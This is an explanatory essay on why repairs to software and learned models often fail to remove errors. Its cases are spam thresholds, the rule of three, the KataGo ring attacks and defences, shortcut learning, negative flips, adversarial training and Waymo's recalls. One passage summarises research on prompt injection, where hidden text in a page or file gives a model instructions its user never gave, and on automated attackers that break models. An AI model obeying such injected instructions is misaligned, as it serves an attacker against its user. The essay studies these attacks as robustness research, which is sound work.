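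Some teams train a second model to correct the output of the first for a slightly different task, and sometimes a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any one of the models can make the whole system less accurate. Engineers can protect a model from changes in its input by giving it a frozen copy of the old version until they have checked the new one, but the copy may go out of date, and someone has to maintain both.

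Ordinary machines have this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini observe that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that was not designed to bear it. A system's parts can also include people. In the school-bus case in Austin, the car stopped correctly, but then drove past the bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

### Moving a threshold

Some repairs only move the point at which software chooses one action over another. For instance, a spam filter scores each message and blocks those that score above a threshold. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve centered on 30 for wanted messages and on 60 for spam, each with a standard deviation of 10.

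| Threshold | Spam let through, per 1,000 | Wanted messages blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 159 | 23 |
| 45 | 67 | 67 |
| 40 | 23 | 159 |

When users complain about spam, an engineer lowers the threshold from 50 to 40, and the filter now catches six sevenths of the spam it used to miss. Then users complain about lost messages, and someone raises the threshold again. Each change does what its author intended, and a repair log would list both as successes.

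To reduce both errors at once, the filter needs better information. If it also checked whether the sender's address was genuine, and this raised the average spam score to 70, a threshold of 50 would let through only 23 spam messages per 1,000 without blocking more wanted ones. NHTSA raised the same trade-off when it asked Tesla whether its changes to reduce needless braking had led to more missed hazards. Retraining can also make a well-chosen threshold unsuitable, because the new model may score the same messages differently.

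### How much a clean record proves

After a repair, engineers watch for the failure to return. If it used to happen every day, a week without it is good evidence that the repair worked. If it happened once in 10,000 encounters with some situation, a few hundred encounters without a failure are almost no evidence, because the failure probably wouldn't have appeared in them even without the repair.

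Let *p* be the probability that the failure occurs in any one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

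*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a failure does not recur in *n* encounters, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, engineers would see no failures in *n* encounters at most 5% of the time. *Missing data as data* credits this rule, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To show that a failure now happens less than once in 10,000 encounters, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

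The table assumes that the failure occurred once in 10,000 encounters before the repair.

| Clean encounters since the repair | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Chance of this record if the repair did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | Less than 0.01% |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. This matters a great deal for silent failures, because an encounter counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If people notice a share *d* of recurrences, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*). When half of them go unnoticed, the engineers need 60,000 encounters instead of 30,000.

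They also need independent encounters. If the failure occurs only when low sun shines on one junction, 30,000 crossings at noon provide no evidence about it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the suspicion that reliability claims become too optimistic when assessors assume independence.

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an observer believed beforehand. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, 1,000 hours without a failure give only an even chance of another 1,000 without one. Strong prior knowledge can reduce the testing needed, but it must have a sound basis. Finding and understanding a faulty line of code gives an engineer that basis, much more than retraining a network and seeing fewer errors does.

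### What a new version does to the evidence

A record of encounters without failure applies to the software version that produced it. Suppose a fleet encounters a certain situation 1,000 times a week and its operator releases new software every six weeks. Each version can accumulate 6,000 encounters without failure, enough to put the failure rate below 1 in 2,000. If the count restarts with every release, the operator never reaches the 30,000 needed to put it below 1 in 10,000, even after years without a failure.

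Discarding all the old evidence after every change is usually too strict, since a new menu colour doesn't invalidate a braking record. But someone has to justify how much of that evidence still applies, and entanglement makes this hard for learned software. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), when a company offers a language model as a service, the version under assessment includes the model's weights, the standing instructions, the documents the model can retrieve, the filters and the rules that route requests. The paper recommends specifying in a reliability claim which changes call for a new assessment.

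Pooling failure records from the old and new versions can hide a bad repair. Suppose the old version failed 10 times in a million encounters, and the new one has failed 10 times in 10,000. The pooled rate is 20 in 1,010,000, or about 1 in 50,000, though the new version fails about once in 1,000 encounters. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) explains that the more data engineers have on an old system, the more slowly a pooled estimate moves towards the new system's true rate. It recommends estimating the effect of the change itself, which takes expert judgement.

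### Why many repairs last

Repairs can still succeed. Yin and colleagues found no such mistake in more than three quarters of the operating system fixes they sampled. Repeated debugging can also make software more reliable. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. That was a 3.6-fold improvement, but total testing had grown nearly 12-fold, so progress was slowing. They attribute the slowdown to frequent faults showing up first, which leaves rarer ones for later repairs.

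Engineers routinely remove a fault for good when they have a precise specification and can reproduce the trigger. Once they understand the fault in the billing program, they can state the rule for every date, make the program crash at will and check that the change stops the crash. The program does the same thing every time it gets the same date, so one run is enough to test that date, and nobody has to wait for 30,000 customers. The rule of three applies when engineers know only that a failure used to occur at some rate.

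### Regression tests, replays and proofs

A regression test stores an input that once caused a failure, together with the correct output, and engineers run it on every new version. If a later change brings the error back, they find out before release. These tests take little effort and are effective at catching known errors that return, but they don't protect against failures on inputs that nobody has stored. With thousands of such tests, engineers can also see which of a learned model's old abilities a change has damaged. Sculley and colleagues suggest measuring results separately for different slices of the data, since the average can improve even when the model gets worse on one group of inputs.

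Simulation replay does something similar for events on the road. Engineers feed the recording of a crash to the new software and see what it would have done. They can also vary the speed, the light or the pedestrian's path to explore which conditions lead to the failure. But even a thousand variations of one crash are not independent encounters, because they share everything the engineers left unchanged. The recording also can't show how other people would have reacted to anything the new software does differently. If the software brakes a second earlier, the simulated reaction of the driver behind is a guess.

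Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, including those nobody has encountered. Ladkin argues that rigorous methods of this kind eliminate whole classes of error. He reports that Praxis, a company known for using them, achieved 0.22 defects per thousand lines in a ship's helicopter-landing system (roughly six defects in about 27,000 lines) and 0.04 in a smart-card project (roughly four in about 100,000). He puts the rate for good practice in general at less than one defect per thousand lines.

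A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If the description leaves out black ice, the proof doesn't cover it. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs didn't give practically complete assurance for any class of real problem. Proof tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is still a gap between the description and the world. The gap is widest for learned software because, as Sculley and colleagues note, people use machine learning precisely where they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. For example, nobody can specify every arrangement of pixels that shows a sofa.

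### Which faults are patchable

Engineers can patch a fault to the extent that they can define the right behaviour, reproduce the failure, find every input it affects, and change the cause without disturbing much else. They also need a way to check the result without waiting for the situation to recur. *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in the Linux Operating System* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) sorted 5,741 bug reports by what triggers the fault and examined how bug type relates to repair time. The table applies these repair conditions to three examples.

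| Condition | Wrong pounds-to-kilograms factor | Concurrency bug | Sofa mistaken for a shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can define the right behaviour | Yes | Usually | Only through examples |
| They can reproduce the failure | Yes | Often not reliably | In recorded cases |
| They can find every affected input | Yes | Sometimes, with a proof | No |
| The change disturbs little else | Yes, unless other code compensates | Often uncertain | No, if they retrain the model |
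| They can check it without new encounters | Yes | Sometimes, with a proof | In recorded cases |

These conditions can be met to varying degrees, and engineers can improve some of them. People could reproduce the Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" once they knew what triggered it. Careful logging can also make a concurrency bug reproducible by recording the order of events that led to a crash.

When engineers can't patch a fault, they may still be able to contain it. The Therac-20's protective circuits, for example, kept patients safe from a software error that nobody had yet found. To contain a fault, engineers only need to know which outcome to prevent. Containment works best when the system can easily reach a safe state. A radiation machine can switch off its beam, but a car in moving traffic has no equivalent.

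## Does training a model on its known errors remove them?

Engineers usually repair a learned model by collecting inputs it got wrong, adding them to the training data with the right answers, and training it again. The model will then probably get those inputs right. Finding out whether it also gets similar inputs right is harder, because someone has to search for the remaining errors. Researchers have searched thoroughly for such errors in the board game Go, where the rules are exact and the best programs play better than any person.

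### KataGo and the circular group

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a search then tries possible sequences of moves. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

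In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The rule worked because people could state the right behaviour exactly for every position.

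The second attacker was much harder to stop. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99%. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, after KataGo had missed numerous chances to save the ring. A check on KataGo's confidence would not have caught this silent failure in time.

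The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, even winning after giving it a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he still couldn't say with confidence that he would win consistently with that head start.

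### Three defences

The first repair began in December 2022, when KataGo's official training run started 0.08% of its games from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the retrained KataGo won all 50 test games against the original attacker with only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against this version, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same trick.

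Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and added two of their own. One was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

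They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's method | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Set positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Set positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Set positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
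| Nine-round arms race | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the tests. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. It does show that a new attacker could find a weakness in each one, usually with much less computing than the defended program had needed. For example, the separately trained attacker took less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it beat.

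The May 2024 version of KataGo is the most direct test of training on known errors, because its developer had added positions from two of the new attacks to the training data in February 2024. A different attacker still beat the updated program with a bigger, more oblong ring.

The defences partly worked. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker once it had trained on the set positions. After the arms race, it lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had already met. New attacks also became less reliable when KataGo searched more, as in the drop from 81% to 4%. The vision transformer helped only to test the explanation, by ruling out convolutional networks as the sole cause.

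A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two kinds of layer and trained the network on a million human games. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's estimated probability of success was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network. But this was a fixed set of games, and KataGo's first repair had also looked good against a fixed attacker. No result has come to light since 2024 in which a strong Go program withstood attackers newly trained against it.

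### Why the repair did not spread

People who have seen the trick find the variants about equally easy to defend against. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that the program doesn't generalise in the same way because ring positions differ in many respects. The ring may enclose a large space, a small one or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or unsettled, and there may be another ring inside the first.

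Eight of the differences he lists can each take two or three forms, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 864 combinations. Some of these may be impossible, but the count also leaves out the size of the ring and the number of empty points next to each group. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but many of them occur in KataGo's games against itself. Rings are rare in those games, so KataGo has too few examples to learn from, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over to rings.

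If all 864 variants occur equally often and training removes the error in 700 of them, a player who forms rings by chance will see 81% fewer failures. But an attacker who can search for the other 164 needs to find only one, and may still win nearly every game. Attack results therefore exaggerate how often a repaired system will fail in ordinary use, where hazards such as fog or a sofa on the road don't adapt to a car's software. They are still good evidence of whether a class of error is gone, which would take far longer to establish from chance encounters.

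Go programs can misjudge rare positions even without an attacker. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem from a Go book whose solution depends on letting the opponent capture some stones to capture others in return. A network of the same general type as KataGo's misjudged it, and the study suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

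The gift attack had a different cause, which examples of rings could not have corrected. KataGo gave away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prohibited the recapture. When the developer changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network had learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters, and that the same shape is usually harmless in real games.

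### When one false cue replaces another

A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) defines a shortcut as a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a network may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. It will score well on similar pictures but fail when the cow is on a beach.

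Engineers can try to make a shortcut useless by replacing the backgrounds or by giving more weight in training to the few cows on sand. But a model may have learned several shortcuts, and suppressing one can increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues documented this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023).

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels by adding up weighted votes from three cues: the animal's shape (weight 16), the background (60) and a watermark left by the photo agency (24). All three normally point to the right animal. Engineers then vary the backgrounds so that they carry no information, and retraining divides the background's weight between the other two cues in proportion to their existing weights, which raises shape to 40 and the watermark to 60.

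| Picture of a cow | Total before the repair | Total after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| All cues point to "cow" | 100 | 100 |
| Background points to "camel" | 16 − 60 + 24 = −20 (wrong) | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| Watermark points to "camel" | 16 + 60 − 24 = 52 | 40 − 60 = −20 (wrong) |

After the repair, the classifier correctly labelled every cow with a misleading background but began mislabelling every cow with a misleading watermark. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, it makes as many mistakes as before, yet it would get a perfect score on a test that checks only backgrounds. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises the usual tests for confirming that a model avoids known shortcuts without checking whether it now uses meaningful features.

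The exchange isn't inevitable, since the repair would have removed both errors if all the lost weight had gone to shape. *Peel, Don't Whack* says that the field has lacked a theory of when suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for suppressing several shortcuts at once, and suggests that a mixture of strong and weak shortcuts may sometimes make a model rely less on the strong ones. It aims to reduce the influence of shortcuts, not eliminate them, and leaves their interactions for further study. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) also lists how shortcuts affect one another as an open problem for language models.

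More training data of the same kind can't show which cue is right. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a model can tell them apart equally well by shape or by background, whether it has a thousand pictures or a billion. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a general result that two different accounts of what causes the label can produce identical training data but imply that different features will remain reliable. Engineers need outside information, such as background labels or pictures edited to put a cow on sand, and they can supply it only for shortcuts they already suspect.

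### New errors behind a better average

Retraining can also introduce errors that have no visible connection with the repair. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. This is a regression in a single answer. A positive flip is the reverse. Average accuracy shows only the difference between the two:

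new errors = old errors − positive flips + negative flips.

Suppose an old model makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 test pictures and its successor makes 800. This improvement can happen in very different ways.

| How the new model relates to the old one | Old errors fixed | New errors introduced | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only repairs | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| It changes moderately | 500 | 300 | 800 |
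| Its errors are independent of the old model's | 920 | 720 | 800 |

In the last row, the new model fixes 92% of the known errors, but nine tenths of the errors it makes are new, and nobody has studied them. Drivers or remote agents who had learned where the old model failed would be watching for the wrong errors.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains why an updated model can fail on examples that the old model got right. Training lowers the overall error without constraining the result on any particular example, so the new model can lose some correct answers while gaining others. The paper describes the same effect for attacks, where a picture that the old model classified correctly even after someone tampered with it may become vulnerable after an update. Language models can also regress when updated, and *Mitigating Negative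 Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) cites earlier work on measuring this.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, with more weight on the examples the old one had got right, since simply copying it would have preserved its mistakes too. They found that negative flips fell further when the old model was an ensemble of several networks, without reducing the new model's accuracy. One possible reason is that an ensemble averages out the random variation of any single training run, so the new model has fewer arbitrary answers to match. These methods make regressions rarer, and regression tests can catch some of the rest.

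### Small changes to pictures

The longest-running case began in 2013, when researchers found that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make a network misclassify it. As a simplified example, take a CIFAR-10 photograph, which consists of 3,072 colour values. Suppose a classifier calculates the correct class's lead by multiplying each value by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adding up the results, and the lead is 0.5. An attacker shifts every value by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction reduces the lead. Each shift reduces it by only 0.0003, but together the 3,072 shifts reduce it by about 0.92, so the correct class now trails by 0.42.

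The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks the network throughout its training. For a picture *x* with correct label *y*, a computer searches for the change *δ*, no larger than a limit *ε* at any value, that causes the largest penalty *L*. Training then adjusts the network's weights *w* to lower that worst penalty, averaged over all the pictures:

minimise over *w* the average of max *L*(*w*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), where every |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*.

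This is the most persistent form of training on known errors, because the search finds new errors as fast as the network learns to handle the old ones. Conditions have also been unusually favourable, since the attacks are easy to define and engineers can generate as many as their resources allow.

Even so, networks are less accurate than people on the usual benchmark, a set of CIFAR-10 pictures altered by a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) beat the previous record by three percentage points using more computing, and matched it using 20% less. From the trend across model sizes and amounts of data, it estimated that reaching human performance would require about 10³⁰ calculations, even with unlimited training pictures. That would take 25,000 of the top graphics processors of the time about 3,000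 years.

People match the original labels on only about 90% of these pictures. In a small study with human volunteers, the researchers estimated that roughly one attacked picture in ten no longer fits its original label, so a person who disagrees with the label is right. No classifier should be expected to score 100% on such a test. The 3,000-year figure is extrapolated from 2024 methods, and a better method could reduce it greatly. Still, it gives little reason to expect that more of the same training will soon fix the problem.

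### Can variety or reasoning cover whole classes of error?

One objection is that the failed repairs used too few examples, or examples that were too similar. The examples made up only a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's training games. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. Finding the attacks was harder. In their arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. They suggest finding attacks faster and training against a population of different opponents instead of one.

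OpenAI has tried something similar with language models, mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or file gives a model instructions that its user never gave. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn that models quickly overfit to small collections of attacks and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They therefore trained an automated attacker on many kinds of task, against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it, and used it to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is its most robust model so far against prompt injection.

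The project's history also supports the sceptics. OpenAI had used weaker versions of the attacker to train each production model since GPT-5.2, but the final version could still reliably break its models up to GPT-5.5. As with KataGo, resisting earlier attackers did not mean resisting a stronger one. GPT-5.6 may be an exception, or a stronger attacker may yet break it. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". A new attacker trained against the finished model would be a more informative test than any attacker used to train it.

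The other reply is that a model can correct its initial errors by reasoning before it acts. KataGo's search is a simple form of such reasoning, and it helps. When the original KataGo's search was increased from 4,096 to ten million visits per move, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 97.3% to 72%, though the second figure is based on only 50 games. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Search worked much better when combined with retraining. After the arms race, increasing KataGo's search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut the separately trained attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, but the ninth attacker from the arms race still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

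Part of the difficulty is that the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges a ring now, it will probably still misjudge it ten moves later, so looking ahead helps only if the search reaches the capture. Search corrected the gift error more easily because the loss was two or three moves away. A language model that checks its own reasoning may have the same problem if the check depends on the belief that caused the mistake.

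## What did robotaxi recalls fix, and what came back?

Unlike researchers studying Go, who can set up as many games as they can afford, a robotaxi company meets its rare cases on public roads and has to repair the software while the cars carry passengers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its driving software at least five times between December 2025 and November 2026. Similar problems followed three of those repairs, which concerned school buses, flooded roads and freeway work zones.

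In the US, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to remedy it. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can send out new software itself, so its cars don't have to visit a garage. It can also file the notice after finishing the repair. Waymo writes the notice, so the causes given in it are the company's own findings unless an investigator has confirmed them.

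### School buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

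The cars had detected the buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. It traces this to a clash between an older feature and a new software release. The older feature keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The release, dated 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the older feature moved the car on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

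Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, the company decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule, and it updated the fleet in stages from 5 to 17 November. The hotfix makes the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after updating the last of them. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

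Austin's school district had counted more. Its lawyers' letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo had written to the district on 5 November to assure it that software updates were in place, but this was premature, because the rollout began that day and took until 17 November. Five of the 19 passes happened after 5 November, but the cars involved may not have had the hotfix yet, so these passes are limited evidence against it.

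The district's later figures suggest that the hotfix helped. By 6 January 2026, the district knew of 20 incidents, only one more than in the letter, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). At the earlier rate, the three or four weeks of school in between would have added about five.

The recall did not end the problem. In December 2025 the district and Waymo jointly collected data to improve the cars' behaviour around its buses, WIRED reported. More incidents followed in January. The NTSB is investigating one on 12 January and one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. On 12 January the car correctly remained stopped until a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, an error the hotfix was not designed to prevent.

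On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. NHTSA also wants to know what caused the incidents. Waymo has given a specific and plausible cause for the autumn 2025 incidents, but nobody has published a cause for the later ones, apart from the agent's wrong answer on 12 January.

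### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It slowed down but drove on into the flooded stretch. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads, its cars could slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane. The sensors had therefore detected the hazard, but the software responded to it wrongly. Waymo doesn't explain why the software responded this way or mention any request for remote assistance.

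Waymo's first remedy made its cars less likely to encounter water but did not change how they responded to it. On the day of the incident, the company narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using new weather rules and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA acknowledged it on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noting that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and requiring an amended report.

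Later in May, a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and the company paused its service there, Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo also paused service in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio that month. Engadget describes the April measure as a software update, but the recall documents mention only limits on where and when the cars run. The Atlanta incident was therefore probably due to a gap in those limits, not the failure of a new way of handling water.

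On 18 November, a storm dropped 58.7 millimetres of rain on central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, and it suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five of its cars still got stuck in flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before Waymo's operators remotely moved the car into the right-hand lane.

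Unlike the car in San Antonio, the car on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). This mistake is much better for a passenger, but it may be worse for an ambulance behind the car. News reports don't make clear whether the other cars had stopped before the water or driven into it. The recall also concerns faster roads than these city streets, so it would be wrong to say that the San Antonio fault had simply returned.

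Five days later, on 23 November, Waymo acted sooner. It suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### Freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025, and the following spring at least 13 of its cars drove into work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of these incidents and the repair. The autumn figures come from Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU.* (2026) and a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

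| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reaches the fleet, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
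| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating conditions to reduce encounters with closures |
| 9 November | Three of the eleven entries happen on this day |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, with the remedy still in development |

Waymo says its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the work zone closures. In the Bay Area, it says, the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car with the second fault may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway. Waymo does not say how many of the seven had each fault.

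Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that on a ride in May he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car "sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). According to TTNews' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, Waymo gave no details of the incidents when it announced the May pause, and the details became public with the recall in June.

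The June software addressed both stated causes by improving the recognition of work zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might already be in a work zone, which could limit the harm even if the other changes failed. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and let remote agents do more to help a car that had entered a work zone. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return to freeways on 29 July, about a month after the date Waymo gave for the first freeway driving.

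Waymo's autumn count starts on 1 October, and none of these accounts mentions an entry between the return and that date. At the end of September, an observer could have concluded that the repair had worked. Then eleven cars entered closed lanes in 40 days. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 5 November as the date when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

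California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits, concluded that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo's corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction. Its order lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too.

The cause of the autumn entries has not been established. Waymo attributes them to "unusual circumstances", which explains little. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a broader explanation in an interview with The Verge, cited in Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* He thinks Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to an "end-to-end" system,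 in which learned software replaces hand-written rules. A familiar object in an unusual setting can mislead such a system.

Koopman's explanation fits the cars that drove between cones, and it resembles what happened to KataGo, which learned some positions and lost to variants of them. But Koopman is judging from outside Waymo, which has not confirmed his explanation. It also fits the school-bus fault less well, because Waymo traced that fault to a specific feature it could override.

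Speed makes all these errors harder to recover from. On a city street, a car that can't interpret a situation can often just brake, but at 100 km/h it would travel almost 280 metres while a remote agent took ten seconds to look and answer.

### Changing behaviour, narrowing the domain, or suspending service

Waymo used three kinds of remedy, and a simple product shows how they differ. Let *m* be the miles the fleet drives, *h* the number of times it meets a certain hazard per mile, and *p* the probability that it handles one such encounter wrongly. The expected number of failures is

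*F* = *mhp*.

New software that changes the car's behaviour lowers *p*. A narrower operational design domain lowers *h*, because the cars avoid places and times where the hazard is likely. Suspension sets *m* to zero for the roads or hours it covers.

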